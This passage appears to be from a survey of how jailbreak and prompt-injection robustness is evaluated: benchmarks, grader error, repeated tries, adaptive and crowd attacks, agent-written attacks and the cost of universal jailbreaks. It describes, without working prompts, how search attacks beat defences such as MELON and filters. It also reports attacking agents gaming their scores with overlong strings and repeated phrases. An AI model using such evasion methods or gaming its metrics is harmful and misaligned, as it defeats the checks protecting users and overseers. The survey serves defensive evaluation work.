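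AgentDojo has had design faults. In the bill-paying example, *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that the attacker's text had replaced the contents of the bill, so no agent could have completed the user's task, however robust it was. According to *StepGuard* (2026), another benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties as well as harmful ones, which should make it harder for an agent to score well by ignoring them all.

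### What a repeatable test is good for

A fixed benchmark lets evaluators compare models under the same conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo and graded them all the same way. Developers can also rerun a benchmark after each update to check whether the model got worse.

When a developer compares two versions of an agent, the individual results are more useful than the total. Suppose that 30 of the 629 attacks succeed against the old version and 30 succeed against the new one. The score is the same, but if the old version resisted 12 of the attacks that now succeed, the update has opened 12 weaknesses and closed 12 others. A red team that improvised new attacks each time could not tell the developer this.

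Repeatability also let Croce and Hein correct dozens of published figures, once they had the models or the code to retrain them.

### Defences tuned to the test

Developers can see the attacks in a public benchmark and can easily build a defence that stops them without making the model much more robust in general. This is one reason low attack success rates, like those first reported for most of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested, can mislead.

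A defence built in good faith can have a milder version of the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against their model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, which had been the hardest to break with this attack. The training helped against every attack they tried, but less against those that worked differently from GCG. On average across a wider set of attacks, both versions of Llama 2 were more robust than the new model.

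If a model resists the attacks its developers trained against much better than it resists other attacks, that is a sign that it was tuned to the known attacks. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 behaviours for testing and forbids developers to tune their models on them. This discourages developers from training models to refuse those specific behaviours, but the attacks are public, so an evaluator who wants to detect tuning to the attacks also has to keep some attacks private.

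### Attacks that are badly implemented or stop early

A low success rate may also mean that the attack did not work properly. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks instead of the models. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image models from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran them against nine models.

Every implementation was allowed 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both passes that produce an answer and passes that calculate which way to change the image. A limit on steps would have been unfair because some attacks use more passes per step than others. The software recorded the best altered image that each attack found within the limit, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

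The next stage of AttackBench measures how close each attack came to the best known result. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any attack had found. They then plotted the model's robust accuracy against the size of change allowed, both for this combined best attack and for each individual attack. A stronger attack lowers accuracy with smaller changes, so its curve has less area beneath it. Suppose the area is 100 for an attack that never succeeds, 20 for the combined best attack and 40 for the attack being scored. That attack scores (100 − 40)/(100 − 20), or 75%. AttackBench ranks the attacks by their average score over the models.

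No attack scored 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several. The differences between implementations of the same attack were more alarming. For one kind of limit on the changes, the step-adjusting attack that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART, a popular library. ART's version started the search five times instead of once, so it used up its budget before looking for small changes. But in some tests on a larger set of images, the original code scored below 40%, while another library's version, which used a different measure of error, scored above 95%. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

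The ART library's low score partly reflects the budget. Five starts could be an advantage with more passes, so the result does not prove that the code is wrong. But naming an attack is not enough to define a test, because two evaluators could both report using this one, with the same number of passes, and reach very different conclusions about the same model.

Evaluators can detect a broken attack by letting it change an image without limit. Any attack on an image model should then succeed every time, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else. One implementation in AttackBench succeeded on only about 38% of images under this condition. A low success rate from that implementation would be almost no evidence that a model is robust, because the attack itself is faulty.

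AttackBench covers only attacks on image classifiers that calculate gradients, and evaluators of jailbreaks still lack an equally simple check.

### Graders that misjudge

Graders make two kinds of mistake: they miss real successes and they count failures as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a grader can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look much safer. In their example, attacks really succeed half the time against both models, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. The figures they give imply the following results for 1,000 replies from each model:

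| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes the grader counts | 380 | 450 |
| Failures the grader counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Grader's mistakes | 200 | 200 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader. This can happen in practice because models fail and refuse in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who noticed that their graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour. Some attacks cause a similar problem by making a model produce nonsense that a grader counts as a success.

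If evaluators check a sample of replies by hand, they can estimate both error rates and correct the score. Let *d* be the share of real successes that the grader detects, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Then, on average:

reported rate = *d* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For model B, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, so the true rate is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. Evaluators need a separate sample for each model and each kind of attack because the error rates may differ.

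False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, and that the grader detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. It will report about 59 successes, of which 9 are real. If the developer then cuts the true success rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.1%. For a fairly robust model, an evaluator should probably check every reported success by hand.

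The goals can also be wrong, and even a perfect grader would not fix that. One widely cited study used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. A model that answers such requests may be behaving as its developer intended. A high success rate without a jailbreak is a sign of this problem, although it can also mean that the model is unsafe.

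### One try or a hundred

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and work the next time. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An evaluator can therefore correctly report the same model's attack success rate as 1% per try or 63% over 100 tries.

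The 63% figure assumes that every goal is equally hard. The same 1% average can hide very different situations:

| Chance of success on each try | Rate with one try | Rate with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 63% |
| 2% for half the goals, none for the rest | 1% | 43% |
| Certain for 1% of the goals, none for the rest | 1% | 1% |

An evaluator who knows only the average success rate for single tries therefore cannot work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in an experiment with two Llama 2 models. When they changed the settings to make replies more varied, the success rate for single tries mostly stayed at around 20%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose. More requests now had a small chance of working, and many of those worked at least once when repeated.

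Some published comparisons have mixed the two ways of counting. In one study, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. For the new method, the study collected 392 replies to each request and used the one that looked most harmful, but for GCG it collected only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate. These figures therefore don't establish whether the new method is better.

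They also tested repetition alone by sending the 160 requests from the widely cited study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with settings that varied the replies. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% against the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two graders were not identical, and some of the requests were harmless anyway. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works well after many tries should first show that it beats sending the plain request as many times.

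The figure an evaluator should use depends on the threat model. The figure for a single try is reasonable for an attacker whose account the company will close after one suspicious request. The figure for many tries better represents an attacker who can repeat the request freely and recognise a good answer. If the attacker cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, one useful reply in 392 may be of little help.

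Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Whether the quantities are comparable depends on the goals, the number of tries and the attacker's other limits, while accuracy depends partly on the grader's errors. Published papers often omit the details needed to check either condition, and evaluators usually can't correct the comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records of each try.

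## Adapting the attack to the defence

When an attack fails, a real attacker can work out what stopped it and try something else. Fixed benchmarks don't capture this, so testers run adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust to beat a particular defence. The results are harder to compare because each defence faces a different attack, but they are much better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

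### How testers adapt an attack

Papers that broke a defence used to describe only the attack that finally worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recorded the whole process of attacking 13 defences, nearly all for image models. For each defence, they read the paper and code and formed a hypothesis about what the defence relied on. They then chose an objective, a number for the attack to increase, and a method of searching for changes to the input that increase it. When an attack failed, they revised the hypothesis and tried again. They kept their attacks as simple as possible because it is easier to find out why a simple attack has failed.

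Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest ten before the image reaches the model. Values of 142 and 143 both become 140, so an attacker who changes one to the other has no effect on the model. Most attacks on image models calculate how the error responds to tiny changes like this. Because the rounding almost always removes them, the attack can't work out which changes would increase the error, even though the model may be as fragile as before.

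A tester who understands this can calculate the direction as if there were no rounding, but still check each result against the real defence. If the calculation favours a higher value, the attack raises 142 to 146. The defence then rounds the value to 150 instead of 140, so a change of four by the attacker becomes a change of ten in the model's input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced a general version of this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the calculation over many runs.

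Other defences require a new objective. A detector that rejects images producing unusual activity inside the model will often catch an attack that aims only for a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image of something else and altered the attack image until both produced similar activity inside the model. They also found that many earlier evaluations had used objectives that an attack could maximise without succeeding, a flaw that no amount of computing power would have fixed.

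### Ten years of broken image defences

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding or scrambling the directions that attacks follow, much as the rounding does. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

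The strongest of the nine defences was adversarial training, in which developers keep generating new attacks during training and teach the model to resist them. The model trained this way still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. AutoAttack later lowered the figure only to 44.04%, so the result has held up well. However, adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, and robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others.

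Developers responded to these failures by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 defences they examined, and the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. These results show that a developer could run an adaptive test, pass peer review and still be badly wrong about a defence's robustness. They do not show that every defence of the period was weak, because the researchers chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas.

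### Checking that the search worked

Some results are clear signs that an attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to be suspicious if a one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, if random guesses find errors that the search missed, or if allowing larger changes does not help the attack. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the developers of a defence called Sabre reported that their 100-step attack did less damage than a one-step attack, and they had not run any adaptive attack.

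Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work with six indicators that a search has gone wrong and a fix for each. But an attack that triggers none of the indicators is not necessarily strong. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item on their own checklist.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct test, in which researchers plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. For each image, they generate some variants well within the allowed limits and others right at the edge. They then retrain only the model's last layer to give the two groups different labels, so that every image has at least one allowed change that alters its label. If the original attack cannot find one, it has missed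 a weakness that exists. The researchers also try random guessing, to check that the planted weakness is not too easy to find.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that stronger attacks broke the other two. This is good evidence that the test identifies weak evaluations. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, since a model's real weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted one.

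### Human jailbreakers against automated attacks

By 2024, standard automated attacks had single-digit percentage success rates against several language model defences. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers attack four defences through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 goals from HarmBench. Each person had 30 minutes per goal and did not know what the others had tried. The table compares the red teamers' success rates with those of six automated attacks on the three defences that the researchers could test both ways.

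| Defence | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Automated attacks made RR and LAT look almost equally robust, but people broke LAT much more often. The people could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message and ran with their default settings. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gap between human and automated attacks came from human ingenuity and how much from the extra turns.

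### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in October 2025 included some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. All their attacks follow the same cycle: propose some candidates, score them, keep the most promising and use them to guide the next proposals. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help. The researchers found these unreliable for language models and ran them against only one defence.
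- Reinforcement learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks. It makes five attempts in each session, sees the response and score each time, and is updated according to how well its sessions went.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates, which a language model rewrites. A second model rates each one from 1 to 10, because a plain record of failures would not show the search which candidates were getting closer.
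- Human attackers write and revise their own attempts.

Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attack generally succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user, and repeating the user's request does little to stop such an attack.

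MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injections. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained to resist jailbreaks, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time.

MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with an instruction to summarise the material it has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time by finding injections that worked only in the first run. When the researchers gave it a full description of MELON, it began writing injections that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

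The results also depend on the model behind the defence. These are success rates on AgentDojo with two of the four models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
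| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would have measured a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search attack was less effective against GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini, and Spotlighting seems to have helped there. But the search ran only once per scenario, with at most 800 queries, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

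PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, resisted the search attack best. But the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence, so some of the filter's robustness may come from blocking too much.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", because they used different benchmarks and attacks. They also left out defences that make the agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Their attack could not have succeeded against these in most of the chosen scenarios, though such defences work only for some tasks. The study therefore does not show that every kind of defence fails.

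### What a crowd's success means

For the fourth family of attack, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know whether they faced a defence, but they could see the agent's responses and revise their attempts. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

The researchers also ran the search attack on 29 of the same scenarios. It succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in 100%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

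A crowd's chance of success grows with its size, just as one attacker's grows with repeated tries. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, at least one will succeed more than 99% of the time. The crowd's success rate is appropriate for a widely used chatbot, where one person's discovery can spread to everyone, but it would badly overstate the threat from an attacker working alone. Comparing the crowd with the search attack is also a little unfair, because the search attack ran only once on each scenario, while dozens or hundreds of people may have tried it independently.

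The share of individual submissions that succeed is also a poor measure of a defence. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but differences in who took part and how hard they tried could easily explain the gap.

The password game Gandalf similarly draws on a crowd, whose players adapt their attacks to the defence they face. Pfister and colleagues combined these attacks with data from ordinary users to measure how much each defence reduces the model's usefulness to legitimate users. They found that instructions telling a model to guard a secret can make its answers less useful even when the model blocks no requests. Limiting the model to a narrow task and combining several defences both worked well. The published attacks are a valuable record of how people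 adapt, but they are static when used to test a new defence, because the players adapted them to Gandalf's defences.

### How much adaptation adds

An attacker who adapts also gets more tries, which would raise the success rate even without adaptation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the effect of adapting from the effect of extra tries. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting a model to reveal a password or approve a paper because of a forged review score. The attacker could see how its earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each time.

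In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded against Claude in 7.9% of contests, against GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and against Gemini in 16.8%. The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds were too few to show everything these attackers could do.

In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 attempts but let only some see their earlier attempts and the responses. Attackers who saw this history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those who didn't succeeded in none. Repetition alone therefore explains little of the improvement, at least in these scenarios.

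When 62 successful attacks were replayed, they succeeded 67% of the time against the model each had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. An evaluator who tests one model with attacks that succeeded on another could easily conclude that the model is robust when the attacks are just poorly suited to it.

Changing the attacker also matters. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, although they also had three times as many contests. Most of the experiments were small. The attackers also sometimes refused to attack, so the success rates probably understate what a willing human could do.

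Adapting the attack can also change how models compare. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, a roughly 18-fold difference. An adaptive search that explored many lines of attack succeeded in 5.02% and 8.75% of attempts, respectively, less than a twofold difference.

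### When the tester is the weak point

An attack described as adaptive can still be weak. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that its attacks, designed by hand for each scenario, succeeded only 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, and concludes that attacks have fallen behind defences. However, the search attack that Nasr and colleagues had already published succeeded 75% of the time against the same model on a different benchmark, AgentDojo. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks differ, but such a large gap suggests that the hand-designed attacks were weak.

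An attack tailored to a defence can succeed less often than an ordinary one. *RATION* (2026) describes a system for limiting what AI agents may do and reports three kinds of attack on it. Two could be revised over as many as 200 runs per task, and the third was a single prompt written by hand to get past the system. The handwritten prompt succeeded less often than the benchmark's static attack. The prompt's writer knew how the system worked but did not revise the prompt after seeing it fail. If a tailored attack does worse than an ordinary one, the tester should keep working on it, and should in any case count the successes of both.

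*RATION* also compares its system with others that it did not subject to tailored attacks, and acknowledges that this may make the others look more robust than they are. *APEX* (2026) instead optimised each attack separately against every defence it compared. Developers who thoroughly test only their own defence put it at a disadvantage in comparisons, which discourages honest testing. Developers also have a reason to test their own work less rigorously, since a successful attack may leave them with nothing to publish or sell. But they know the defence better than anyone. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand and then to make it easy for outsiders to try.

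When an adaptive test fails to break a defence, readers need to know who ran it, what they knew, what they tried and how many attempts they made. Evidence that the same team has broken similar defences would help a great deal, because without it the failure may reflect the team's limited skill more than the model's robustness.

### AI agents as adaptive attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If AI agents could design these attacks, evaluators could test every defence with the same attacker, instructions and budget, and the attacker would still adapt to each defence. They could also repeat the test later.

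*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how close agents were to adapting attacks on their own. An agent receives the paper and code for an image defence and has to write a program that breaks it. The researchers started from more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with published code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from only 46 of these papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier versions of known defences from a self-study course.

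In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The gap between models was also smaller on the exercises. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75%, but on the real defences Opus 4 broke 30% and Sonnet 13%. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

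In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved the attack algorithms themselves. Each agent started with a library of more than 30 published attacks and their results. It wrote a new version, tested it, studied the outcome and tried again, typically about 100 times. Against an OpenAI model that filters out unsafe messages, the best existing attack got 19 of 40 dangerous requests through, and the agent's best attack got 32 through. Against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, the best agent-written attacks made the model output a chosen word every time, while the best earlier attack did so 82% of the time.

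The agents had developed those last attacks on unrelated models and had never seen MetaSecAlign, so they reached 100% with a better general-purpose attack rather than by studying the defence and finding its weak point. The attacks also need access to the model's internals. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library. Even so, their attacks beat every existing one, including versions that the researchers had tuned with standard software.

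Automated attackers can also raise their scores without finding better attacks. When one agent ran out of real improvements, it started using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for random starting points that happened to score well. This improved its score on the practice target but did not help on the targets the researchers had held back. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker similarly learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Evaluators need held-out targets and manual checks to catch such behaviour.

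*Claudini* argues that no claim of robustness is credible unless the defence survives attacks of this kind. This seems a reasonable minimum standard, and some defences may meet it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, tested ten defences against prompt injection. Five almost completely stopped the static attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attack succeeded more often than the static one against four of those five, but not against Progent, which checks the agent's actions against fixed rules.

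*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the attacker needed to make such a result convincing, one who knows the rules, optimises against them and also tries to manipulate any person who has to approve the agent's actions. Holding up against that attacker would be real evidence that defences like Progent are stronger than earlier ones. Developers could still tune a defence to stop one well-known attacking agent, as they have tuned defences to static benchmarks, so evaluators will need to keep changing the attacking agent and keep using some human attackers.

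## Measuring the effort and skill an attack takes

Adaptive attacks have beaten most of the defences researchers have tried them on, so a success rate alone may not distinguish a model that can be broken immediately from one that takes days to break. The difference matters because attackers have limited budgets. A fraudster who expects to make $500 from a scam won't spend $5,000 on a jailbreak, though a terrorist group might. Evaluators have therefore begun to report how much computation, money or expert time a successful attack takes.

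*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes an attacker who wants a libellous article about someone famous. One model writes it straight away, and another refuses nine times and writes it on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%. Security engineers avoid this problem in other systems by estimating a "work factor", the amount of computation an attacker needs to break in.

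### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A TFLOP is a trillion of them. Passing text through a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens

One way to measure an attack's effort is to add up the computation used by the target, any model that helps write the attack, and the grader. The attack is given a limited number of steps and stops as soon as it succeeds. Evaluators record the share of goals it achieves within the limit and the average computation it uses per goal. Repeating this with progressively higher limits and plotting the share of goals achieved against the average computation gives a risk-compute curve.

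Suppose an attack uses 10 TFLOPs per step on each of four goals. It achieves one goal on the first step and another on the second, and never achieves the other two. With a limit of one step, it succeeds on 25% of goals and uses an average of 10 TFLOPs per goal. With a limit of two steps, it succeeds on 50% and uses an average of (10 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4, or 17.5 TFLOPs. With a limit of ten, the average rises to 57.5 TFLOPs but the success rate stays at 50%, so the curve of success rate against compute is flat after the second step.

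Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the computation needed to reach 50% success. These are their results on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about seven billion weights:

| Attack | Computation to reach 50% success | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (GCG) | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

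The gradient attack needed about 17.5 times as much computation as the templates. At every step it tries 128 candidate changes, and working out which changes to try takes about as much computation as trying three more. For a 100-token text, one step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 operations, or about 183 TFLOPs. A template attack picks one of eight known tricks at random and needs only one reply from the target, which takes about 3.5 TFLOPs for 250 tokens. An evaluator who ran only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated how hard the model was to break.

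The compute needed for the least demanding attack is therefore the figure to track. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the smallest version, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, slightly raised the compute needed for the templates, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. It also made the gradient attack more effective. The attack never reached 50% success against the original model, but reached it against the safety-trained version at 189 TFLOPs.

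These amounts of computation are tiny. The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 goals, or one to three minutes per goal. Almost any attacker has the resources for that, at least against models of this size. The figures exclude the work of inventing the templates, and a gradient attack requires access to the model's weights, which an attacker can't get by buying more computation. The totals are also rough. By the paper's own formula, a single reading by the grader takes around 30 TFLOPs, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 22.8 for the templates. The measure is more useful for ranking attacks than for deciding whether someone has the computing resources for one.

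### Money: FAR.AI's leaderboard

People who attack commercial models pay for each query, so an evaluator can estimate an attack's cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for the flagship models of four companies. They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and ran the tests in June and July 2026. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Studies define "most" differently, and this one required success on at least 75% of requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats.

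Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, largely from public sources. The blocks were 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways of transforming the text, and 6 follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations that a program drew at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose, all of them static attacks.

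Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each had to pass three stages, separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage uses few resources and rejects few good candidates. A combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing this stage, and one that works on 25% has about an 11% chance of passing.

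The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain, with the rate per combination tested.

| Model | Random search (1,000) | Rate | Expert choice (500) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The expert tried half as many combinations as random search, so comparing raw counts understates the value of expertise. Per combination, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini.

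A language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it complied with the request, addressed the attacker's goal and contained enough of the harmful information on a prepared list. Timm and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with human ones on 600 replies, and the two agreed on 89%. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These figures follow a second, blind review of the 84 replies on which the grader and the humans had first disagreed. Before that review, the grader's miss rate was 28.5%. Nobody reviewed the replies on which they had agreed, so the review probably biased the figures in the grader's favour.

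These misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. With the grader's error rates, the earlier correction formula gives (0.75 − 0.023)/(0.764 − 0.023), or 0.98. A combination would therefore have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to count 75%, unless the grader misses fewer successes when a jailbreak works well. In biology the grader missed 20 of 60 real successes, so on average it would count only 67% for a jailbreak that worked every time. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The grader's misses can't have made passing impossible, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3.

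The grader's miss rate on the most robust models is unknown, because the human reviewers checked 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes.

### Turning the search into a price

The simplest price is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By this measure, random search cost about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what such an attacker would expect to spend:

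cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

The imagined attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If a combination works on at least half of them, the attacker tries it on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, to confirm that it is universal. The attacker needs 103 requests to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a combination and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen, the attacker makes 8 + 95*s* attempts per combination on average.

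The number of combinations tried is the size of the pool divided by the expected number that would pass both tests. The redundancy factor raises the estimated effort to account for near-copies, since ten working jailbreaks that all use the same trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten that use different tricks.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 combinations, 10% pass the screen, and 50 would pass both tests. Each attempt costs 5 cents and the redundancy factor is 2. The attacker works through 20 combinations, making 17.5 attempts at each, so the cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 2 = $35.

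The cost of breaking a model depends heavily on how the attacker works. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attacker who screens combinations first would expect to pay $206, and one who tests every combination on 103 requests would pay $954. The models stayed in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the leaderboard is much better evidence of which model is harder to break than of how much it costs to break one.

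All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude wages. The announcement also overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

### When nothing succeeds

The formula doesn't work for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because dividing by zero successes gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the cost with a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

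Suppose that a share *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random draws all miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* misses, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

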